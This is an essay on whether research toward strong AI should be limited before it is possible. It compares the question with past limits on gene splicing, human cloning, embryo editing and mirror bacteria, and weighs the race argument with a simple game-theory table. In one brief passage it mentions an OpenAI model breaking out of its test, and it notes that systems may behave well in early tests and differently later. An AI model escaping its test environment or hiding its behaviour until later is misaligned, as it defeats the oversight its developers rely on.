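In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora’s Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno compared AI research with animal research. Scientists who want to put human neurons into a monkey embryo face many rules, partly because they might inadvertently create a "smart" animal. When Moreno wrote, no rules covered engineering that might produce a machine with general intelligence, though he thought such a machine far more likely than a smart animal. Mice with human brain cells may be no cleverer than other mice, and even genetic changes that help mice run mazes leave them within the normal range for a mouse.

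The contrast is striking, but the two kinds of oversight have partly different purposes. Rules on animal experiments protect the animal from suffering, and rules on human neurons also reflect unease about blurring the line between species. Neither concern is a reason to review research on a machine, unless the machine can suffer. Moreno gives a better reason, which is that a recall may be pointless once a machine has surpassed its makers. In that case, Milton's "thereafter" comes too late.

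Moreno suggested that companies assess the implications before they take critical steps, as drug developers do before a clinical trial, and that a public agency might check that they had. This would be milder than a ban and more useful than reviewing every student project. But it depends on someone recognising a critical step, and Moreno expected people to keep arguing about whether general intelligence had arrived even after it had.

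### Have rules deterred AI research?

If early rules amount to censorship, we would expect some researchers to have abandoned work because of them. Computer science has a few clear cases. Bernstein spent years in court over whether he could publish a program. In April 2001, Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in digital music protection after the recording industry warned that they could face legal action if they presented it. They presented it four months later, in August, after going to court themselves.

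The evidence about AI is much thinner. Barkley and Chinault warn that licences could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models, but they give no figures for abandoned projects. Their main example of a threshold, SB 1047, never took effect because California's governor vetoed it in 2024. LaGrandeur (2020) wrote in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?* that regulation of research by outsiders can be counterproductive and slow down useful technology. His example was the European proposal to make robots legal persons, which also never became law and wouldn't have stopped an experiment if it had. LaGrandeur still thought some outside regulation would be necessary, and asked why AI shouldn't have something like the agency that certifies aircraft.

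Rules have affected where companies release their models. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of Llama that handles images as well as text from the European Union because regulators there were too unpredictable. European researchers lost easy access to a useful tool, which harms science, but Meta still trained the model.

Company rules may have deterred some researchers more than government rules have. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) that outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI models risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of service forbid many of the tests. They wanted companies to promise to protect work done in good faith. A government that required such protection would make research freer by regulating AI companies.

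The events of 2026 haven't settled the matter. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through Congress. OpenAI voluntarily paused the training of its most capable models the same month. Florida was trying to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards, so fear of the law may have played some part, though nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much.

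Deterred research is hard to count because, as Milton observed, people don't notice what never appears. AI has progressed so fast since 2023 that rules are unlikely to have held the largest companies back very much, but a small university group may still have read a vague bill and chosen another topic. A licence limited to the largest training runs would involve only a few companies, and officials could at least ask them what they had cancelled. If a rule reached every computer science department, most of the research it prevented would leave no record.

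## What happened when other sciences set limits early?

Biologists have set limits on their own research several times in the past fifty years, sometimes long before anyone could do what they feared. We can compare these cases by how far off the danger was, who set the limit, how much it hindered research and whether the fear came true.

### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg had no good answer and postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to move genes into bacteria, and other laboratories began asking for their materials.

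Berg met a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and in July eleven scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated hazard rose. They wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals not found in the gut. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines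 for the researchers it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of forbidden experiments.

The rules did not stay strict for long. Scientists at the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to gene splicing since.

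The strictest rules slowed some work. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required the highest level of containment. The team flew to Porton Down, a former British germ warfare laboratory, worked there for weeks under elaborate precautions, and found that it had cloned rat insulin from a contaminated sample. Meanwhile Genentech had made human insulin using a gene its partners had built from chemicals, a method that faced much lighter rules. Patients could buy that insulin within five years, so the rules probably delayed medicine only a little.

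Berg regarded Asilomar as a success because the research went ahead safely and the public came to trust it. James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at the meeting for ending the restrictions and later called the alarm a mistake. From what we know now, Watson was right about the hazard, but the experiments that showed this came after 1975. The biologists could relax their rules because they had kept testing whether the rules were needed.

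Another critic, Senator Edward Kennedy, complained a few months later that scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says it began to set guidelines only after lawyers had mentioned liability. Cambridge, Massachusetts, included the public in 1976, when its city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of residents studied them. Some scientists had expected panic, but the panel let the work continue with a few extra safeguards.

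Asilomar is a weaker precedent for early rules on strong AI than people often suppose, because Berg and his colleagues already knew how to recombine DNA. They could name the bacteria and genes that worried them, and could have done the dangerous experiments within weeks. When AI researchers met at the same place in 2009, nobody could have listed which experiments to postpone. The comparison fits better today because AI companies have a method that works.

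### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Human cloning might have been a few years away, and President Clinton barred federal money for it within two weeks of the announcement. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb.

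An international treaty was much harder to reach. In 2001 France and Germany proposed one to ban cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. Governments could not agree on it because the United States and others wanted it to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning. UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008) gives the vote as 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions.

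No one has produced a verified cloned child, though scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018. The United States never passed a federal law against cloning a child. Medicine has lost almost nothing because of the limit, which has probably held mostly because cloning often fails, could badly injure the child, and offers very little to parents who have other ways to start a family.

The limit on editing the genes of future children failed sooner. In 2012, biologists showed that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Three years later, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee opposed any genetic change that a person's descendants would inherit. The committee warned in a report covered by UN News (2015) that such changes would "renew eugenics". Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and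 society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but He's team had washed his sperm to prevent transmission, so the editing met no medical need. It also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus.

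Within days of He Jiankui's announcement that he had helped create gene-edited babies, UNESCO issued a statement, reposted by the Indian science policy blog CSSP JNU (2018), reminding governments that its committee had asked for a moratorium. The following year, a World Health Organization committee called clinical use irresponsible "at this time". In *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*, the Center for Genetics and Society responded by asking why the committee didn't endorse a moratorium too. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

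Chinese guidelines had forbidden what He did since 2003, but they carried no real penalty, and China added the offence to its criminal code only after the births. The fear that someone would edit children recklessly came true within three years of the summit. No further births are known, so the prison sentence and other scientists' outrage may have worked better than the original statements. Some American start-ups have since raised money to study embryo editing, which suggests the question is still open.

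### The machines that never came

Fears about nanotechnology took the opposite course. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build copies of themselves from whatever lay around them. If they escaped, they might consume every living thing, an outcome that people came to call grey goo. Bill Joy's essay made the idea famous in 2000, and in 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of responsible nanotechnology that was to include self-replicating machines. (Congress also put the use of nanotechnology to develop AI on the list.)

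Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built such a machine or come close. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that one would appear in the foreseeable future, and were more worried about the safety of inhaling tiny particles. Drexler himself argued that year that factories would have no use for machines that roam about and feed themselves. The rules that governments adopted concern ordinary products. One European rule, for example, requires labels to identify nanoparticles in cosmetics.

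The scare did little harm because nobody turned it into a ban. If legislators had written a detailed law on self-replicating machines in 2000, it would have sat unused, much as Liu Yanhong predicts for laws on strong AI. But hardly anyone was trying to build those machines, and the money went into coatings, chips and drugs. By contrast, some of the world's richest companies say openly that they are trying to build strong AI.

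### Mirror bacteria

Microbiologists now worry about mirror bacteria, which would be small, copy themselves and have few natural enemies, and they have a much better account of how someone could make them. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in its proteins are left-handed. In a mirror bacterium, which scientists could in theory build, every such molecule would be reversed.

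When chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, two colleagues at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Few people paid attention. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the foundation made two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million, to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells.

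Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the danger at about the same time, with money from a foundation then called Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then consulted other specialists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. It came to include Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants.

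In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, but they failed to rule out the danger. Much of the immune system recognises invaders by the shape of their molecules, so it might not notice a mirror bacterium, which could then multiply in people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might not starve in a world of left-handed protein either, because some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on those alone.

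Adamala and colleagues also rejected the remedy that had helped reassure the biologists at Asilomar. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a chemical absent from nature, as Curtiss did with his *E. coli*. But the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and someone could fairly easily remove the safeguard once a safe version existed. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

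"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" judged that the ability to make mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. It still recommended banning research aimed at making mirror bacteria and asked funders to refuse to support it. It also sought to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, so that anyone who ignored the ban would still face several difficult and expensive steps. It proposed no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could make good drugs.

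Their reasoning about timing is the lead-time argument. Drew Endy, one of the 38, told Stanford University (2024) that an attempt to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million and that nobody had yet organised one. He thought people needed to speak up and act ten years in advance, before a single group or country tried it. His Stanford colleague Mark Davis guessed that the knowledge to do it might exist in 10 or 20 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) put the wait at 10 to 30 years, the same range as in early 2025.

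### What people have done about mirror life

Funders moved first, and several in the United States, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they won't pay for research that leads to a mirror organism. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Germany's biosafety commission independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). At a 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.

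UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The US National Academies held a workshop. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and argued in a brief published by United Nations University that international guardrails should be in place well before anyone can make it.

None of this legally prohibits making a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a narrow moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life. The 2024 co-authors don't believe anyone is doing such research now, and stopping has so far meant that scientists dropped or scaled back a handful of projects.

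The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, wants officials to start work on treaties and legislation to prevent mirror life, since both take a long time. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting rules as evidence comes in would give little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and defences might fail as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They also want the United States to work with China from the start, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so.

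### The researchers who object

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, has made the fullest case that hard limits on mirror-image biology would come too early. In a Nature article, Zhu (2025) compared them to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. His group spent nearly four years making a mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest of its kind at the time. It had been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and was still years away. A living cell has hundreds or thousands of components, and nobody can assemble even an ordinary cell from its parts.

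Zhu would have governments wait until somebody builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts before they bring in rules against harmful mirror organisms. He thinks there would still be time because a mirror cell is so much harder to build. This works like the if-then commitments of AI companies, except that it would be much easier to agree that a cell was copying itself than that an AI model had become dangerous. But waiting is safe only if the remaining steps take longer than governments need to pass a law. Adamala and colleagues expect that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, they could use the same method with mirror parts as soon as they have them.

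Zhu also warned that if remote possibilities justify a moratorium here, they would justify precautionary rules in many fields, including computer science. People who want early rules for AI would accept that conclusion. The better reply is that the case against mirror bacteria rests on a detailed account of how they would survive and spread, and on how little anyone would lose without them, rather than on a remote possibility alone.

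Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, compared the warning about mirror bacteria to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime thirty years later (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Scientific American). He expects a mirror bacterium to compete badly and die out. The transistor is a poor comparison because it had enormous uses and no good substitute. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and even the biologists who once wanted to create the bacteria now see limited benefits in them.

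A more serious objection is that the danger is unproven. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, is among the doubters in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). He points out that short mirror-image chains of amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animals. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, though Fady's computer simulations suggest that few would. The evidence on immunity is less certain, partly because some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both forms, and the immune system can recognise both.

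Researchers can settle part of this dispute by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, and Fady's centre is offering grants for such experiments. A halt to building mirror bacteria therefore still allows much of the useful research, but not all of it. Experts whom the British government convened in January 2025 thought many of the risks would stay unclear unless mirror life came into being, according to minutes quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on how to detect mirror life.

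Even people who accept the danger disagree about mirror ribosomes. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks the rest of the path would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants the ribosomes because they could make drugs much faster. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept them if nobody then put one in a cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins and who signed the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then be enough to cause it. A broader ban gives more protection but stops more useful work, and the diplomats who sought one on cloning ended up without a treaty. Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA, at the panel described in its *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), preferred clear, narrow red lines to frameworks meant to anticipate every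 danger.

### When early limits hold

Early limits seem to hold best when few groups can do the forbidden thing, everyone can tell whether someone has done it, and people can get most of what they want another way. The table leaves out nanotechnology, where nobody set a limit that could be broken.

| Case | Few groups able to do it? | Clear line? | Good substitute? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
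| Gene splicing, 1974 | Yes, at first | Yes, two kinds of experiment | Yes, safer experiments and weakened bacteria | Held until scientists relaxed it |
| Cloned children | Fairly few | Yes, a cloned embryo in a womb | Usually | No verified birth |
| Edited children | No | Yes, an edited embryo in a womb | Usually | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes for a whole bacterium, disputed for its parts | Yes | No known attempt |
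| Strong AI | For now, at the largest scale | No | For some purposes | No general limit to test |

Five cases can't prove much, especially when they are the ones people chose to remember. But the two limits involving children are useful to compare, since both had a clear line and a substitute. Only the one that a small team could cross with cheap tools was broken.

AI partly meets the condition about numbers. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers, whom officials could watch much as Adamala and colleagues would watch sales of mirror DNA components. But better training methods are eroding that advantage, and the fact that there are few companies doesn't mean that they want to stop. Nobody provided the $500 million that Endy thought would buy an attempt at a mirror cell, whereas four American technology companies spent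 roughly $400 billion in 2025, or about $500 million every half day, on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI.

AI meets the condition of a clear line least well. A doctor knows whether a patient is carrying an edited embryo, but no comparable sign would show that strong AI had arrived. A threshold for computing power applies to an ingredient, as does the proposed limit on mirror genomes. But biologists know roughly what a mirror genome would allow someone to build, while developers know less about what a given amount of computing power would allow.

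Specialised systems like AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else, could bring a good part of the medical benefit people want from strong AI. But other benefits are harder to separate from the danger. Oehm finds the debate over mirror life easier than most because the useful molecules are not very dangerous, and little benefit would come from making the dangerous bacteria. With AI, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks in any field is both what worries people most and what companies hope to sell.

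## Should AI researchers hold back by choice, and would others go ahead anyway?

Biologists would lose fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria, and Zhou Zhihua, who studies machine learning at Nanjing University, thinks AI researchers can likewise do without strong AI. He argued this in January 2018 in "Views on Artificial General Intelligence", a two-page article in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. By strong AI he meant a machine with a mind and intentions of its own. He wrote that mainstream researchers had never worked towards such a machine and that their methods wouldn't lead to one by themselves. He also argued that nobody should try to build one, even if it were possible, because it might threaten people's survival.

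Zhou was asking very little of his colleagues, who had nothing to stop if none of them was working towards strong AI. In a People's Daily profile from November 2017, he compared AI to aircraft. People watched birds and built aeroplanes, which fly higher and farther than birds but can't give birth to "little airplanes". Engineers copied only the ability they wanted. The comparison is less reassuring for software, because a program needs no mind to make copies of itself.

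### Huang's reply

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, answered Zhou in the magazine's next issue. He argued that people would never be content with weak AI, that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence, and that science still had to solve ultimate problems such as the mystery of consciousness. The first two points are predictions, which may show that Zhou's appeal would fail but not that researchers would be right to ignore it. The third is a reason to do the research, though scientists can also study consciousness in brains.

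*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, describes an article Huang wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the human brain, and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether it would bring angels or devils.

In their 2021 paper on technical safeguards, Huang and six colleagues, including Liu Yuqing and Gao Wen, described both sides of the 2018 exchange. They concluded that researchers and programmers needed effective safeguards and codes of conduct while the research continued. They warned that a system's good behaviour in early tests can't show how it will behave later, because it may develop its own strategies. They wanted explicit limits on what a system may do, and monitoring that could interrupt it.

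The paper's warnings are stronger than its remedies. Huang and his colleagues wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, but recommended that humanity design a controlled one. They wanted AGI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, yet wanted to build it with methods that let a machine learn how to learn. They proposed evolving human values inside a machine, then called this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also points out this inconsistency. A reader who believed the warnings might reasonably side with Zhou.

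Huang himself later signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. In a 2025 interview he claimed the letter was why OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5. This is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models since the letter. He also said that people should respond to a sharp spear by building stronger shields, not by blunting the spear. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little of the research needed to build such shields.

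Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and ability to advance together, and his laboratory does a good deal of safety research. He calls his idea the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of safety against ability would rise at 45 degrees. But the two have no common unit, so a company could make almost any record look like 45 degrees by choosing the graph's scales.

### Do people need more than tools?

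Zhou Zhihua returned to the subject in a forum among seven Chinese scientists for the journal National Science Review, which Zhao (2022) recorded in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. Zhou said that computer scientists want intelligent tools that obey and help people, so they have no need to create self-conscious organisms that may disobey or even replace people.

Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed. Tan welcomed the use of one system for several tasks, but thought AI that realises human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary" and should not be a major direction for research. Tan considered specialised programs sufficient. A few respondents to Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey had made a similar point, writing that people could get the benefits of strong AI by other means.

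The psychologist Fu Xiaolan objected that people may want machines that can join human society and cooperate with them as counterparts. Such machines would have to recognise emotions and respond suitably, which seemed to Fu to require self-consciousness. Zhou replied that programmers were already developing systems that exhibit emotion, and that it was hard to say these systems really had any. He seems right about this, since many people now confide in chatbots whose makers didn't have to settle whether the chatbots feel anything. But this also means that a machine can acquire many human abilities without becoming the kind Zhou wanted to avoid.

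Gu Yong, a neuroscientist, thought some parts of consciousness would be useful to AI. A driverless car, for example, needs to recognise what other drivers intend. Gu also described a robot arm that learned a model of its own body by moving at random, then used the model to drop balls into a cup. When engineers modified the arm, it learned a new model. Few people would call the arm self-conscious. Engineers could add abilities like these one at a time, each for a good practical reason, without ever taking a step that Zhou had clearly warned against.

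Obedience is also a matter of degree. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that people who want intelligent machines can't make them obey completely and must allow them some freedom and initiative. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test was a tool that had been given a task, and its initiative led to the breakout.

### What researchers meant to build

Zhou's advice is about what researchers aim at, and it could easily become a rule against research intended to produce strong AI. The history of language models shows how such a rule could fail. OpenAI, which has openly aimed at AGI since at least 2018, built its GPT models on the design that Google researchers had tested on translation. The rule would have let the Google team publish and might have stopped OpenAI, but OpenAI could have avoided it by describing its goal as a better writing assistant.

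McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, discussed Bill Joy's proposal that scientists take an oath against research that could lead to machines displacing humanity. He thought that many scientists would refuse because they didn't share Joy's forecast, that governments would want them to continue for military reasons, and that industry would pay them well to break their word. Even those who wanted to keep the oath would struggle, because scientists can't easily predict which discoveries will drive AI forward.

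Some researchers thought strong AI would probably never arrive. *“Weak AI” is Likely to Never Become “Strong AI”* (2021) takes its terms from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding the language. Searle used "strong AI" to mean a machine with a real mind, so language models don't prove the title wrong. But a researcher who relied on it would have seen no reason to hold back, and AI developed the abilities that worry people anyway.

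Laws can sometimes regulate by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to hold germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector who finds a tonne of anthrax can infer the purpose from the amount. With AI, the ability people fear is often the same one that peaceful uses require, so an inspector would learn little about an owner's intentions from finding a large cluster of chips running a general-purpose model. A declared aim can still justify closer questions, but a rule based only on intention would mostly restrain people who are honest about their goals.

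### Metzinger's moratorium

To protect the machines themselves, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in "Artificial Suffering" (2021) for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He expected people to refine the ban as they learned more, and allowed that they might repeal it early or extend it.

Metzinger's main reason is that conscious machines might suffer and, because people can copy software, one suffering system could become millions. He called this an explosion of negative phenomenology, meaning bad experience. Since nobody has an accepted theory of consciousness, the people responsible might not notice the suffering. Metzinger proposed four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself as a self, have states that feel bad to it, and be unable to recognise those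 states as mere representations. Gu's robot arm had something like the second, in a very simple form. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of the four conditions, they could prevent the suffering.

Because Metzinger's ban uses the words "knowingly risks", its scope depends on what researchers believe. Ye Liangfang, who thinks conscious AI is impossible, could train any system without knowingly taking the risk. Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that some current system was conscious. On that estimate, every leading laboratory is knowingly taking the risk, and the ban would stop most of their work.

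Another reply is that a ban could prevent people from learning how to avoid the harm. In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed principles that would allow research on conscious AI if it helps people understand the subject, proceeds in stages and includes safeguards against suffering. Metzinger would also allow theoretical work, so the disagreement is mainly about experiments. Some people also object that conscious machines might enjoy their lives. That possibility deserves some weight, but it is a weak reason to create a mind before anyone can tell whether it is in pain.

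Metzinger's moratorium would do little to protect people from a dangerous machine that feels nothing. It would also run until 2050, long after many forecasters now expect strong AI, so it would require far more restraint than Zhou's appeal did in 2018.

### The race objection

A researcher who resigns from a project changes little if someone else takes the job. Anthropic makes a similar argument for building a technology it considers dangerous. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it says, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This may be true, but every company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be more careful than each other.

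The argument becomes harsher when it is applied to countries. Lin Longnian, in Shanghai, feared that China would fall behind if it stopped. McGinnis, writing from the American side, argued that nobody could regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". In his view, computing power matters so much to armies that governments won't give it up, and a country that did so alone would give hostile states more reason to continue. He thought a treaty would fail because inspectors had struggled even with nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea, and people could do AI research in a garage.

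McGinnis preferred public funding of "friendly AI", meaning AI that won't decide by itself to harm people, to regulation. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as they do in medical research. He thought the fear of hostile machines came largely from imagining that AI would have the drive for power that evolution gave animals. He accepted that a machine might be indifferent to people, but thought programmers could fairly easily make it take account of human values. Developers have been trying for years and still can't do this reliably.

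The garage example is also less convincing now that the most capable models come from a few very large data centres. But his argument remains strong against a ban on ideas, because a researcher can still have an important idea in a garage.

There is evidence that others would go ahead. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes China as "vigorously pursuing" advanced general AI with state support. It also reports that by 2018, the year of Zhou's article, Chinese military academics had called for more research on using AGI and superintelligence in weapons. But Chinese readers could find just as much evidence that the United States would go ahead, and each country's fear gives the other more reason to hurry.

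CSET also warns about China's "second mover advantage", its skill at finding foreign innovations and putting them to use. This slightly weakens the race objection, because if a rival advances partly by copying the leader, a leader that stops will also slow the rival, at least until the rival catches up.

### Does speed make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI is a matter of national security but disputes that removing safety rules helps. Abiri argues that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for speed may therefore still face the resulting danger long after its lead is gone.

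Those percentages overstate the case somewhat. Test scores tend to bunch together as systems approach the top, and a two per cent gap doesn't show how many months it would take to close. But other companies have repeatedly matched new models within months, so the general point is sound for the systems built so far.

Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation, because companies and investors like to know what the law requires. Abiri credits environmental standards, for example, with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers could switch to electric cars and still sell people transport. A company that stopped developing strong AI could turn to specialised systems, as Tan would like, but might not be able to sell them for the same work.

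Abiri's most important claim is that unsafe AI harms the country that builds it. Criminals and hostile governments can use the same systems for propaganda, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a machine that escapes control is as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. This is a strong reply to anyone who would abolish safety rules to win a race. It doesn't show that a country should stop developing AI. Abiri proposes stronger regulation while development continues.

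### When does holding back alone lose?

Game theory helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two countries each choose whether to build strong AI now or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds it safely, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If there is a disaster, both lose 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and haste makes a disaster more likely.

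The table gives the expected result for a country in each situation, under three assumptions about the danger. For example, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a country that builds alone can expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8.

| Chance of disaster: one builder / both racing | Build alone | Hold back while the other builds | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 5% | 7.8 | −11.8 | −5 |
| 12% / 15% | −3.2 | −20.8 | −15 |
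| 20% / 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 |

When the danger is small, McGinnis is right about the incentives. Each of two countries does better by building strong AI, whether or not the other builds it, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises aren't enough to solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its word, so they would need inspections and penalties.

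At 12 per cent, a country would build only if it expected the other to build, and would otherwise hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In this situation, good evidence about what the other country is doing matters more than penalties. CSET proposed a team of about a dozen people to follow Chinese AI through open sources, watching for signs such as new buildings, growing computing power and well-known researchers who disappear from view. The team was meant to warn of a Chinese lead, but it could also help confirm a Chinese pause.

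In the last row, a country should hold back even if its rival goes ahead. It will probably suffer either way, but joining the race would make a disaster even more likely.

The value of winning matters as much as the danger. If rivals soon catch up, as Abiri argues, and a lead is therefore worth only 1, a country that builds alone can expect about −1 even with the smallest danger in the table. Holding back while the other builds yields about −3, still better than the −5 from racing. Supporters of a race would reply that strong AI is different from chatbots because, if it can speed up its own improvement, a lead of a few months might become permanent and be worth far more than 10. But rapid self-improvement is also one of the main reasons to fear losing control, so people who raise their estimate of the value of winning for this reason should also raise their estimate of the chance of disaster.

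Countries act on what they believe about the danger, so a government that thinks the risk is 2 per cent will build even if the true figure is 20. A more worried neighbour can't protect itself by holding back. The problem gets worse with more players. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Laboratories read one another's research, so their mistakes aren't independent, but voluntary restraint still depends heavily on the least worried of them.

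The game also leaves out partial restraint. A country that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on safety without falling behind, and a company will sometimes pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Such pauses are easiest for a leader, and they can't last much longer than the lead.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short text that people who want everyone to stop together can support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

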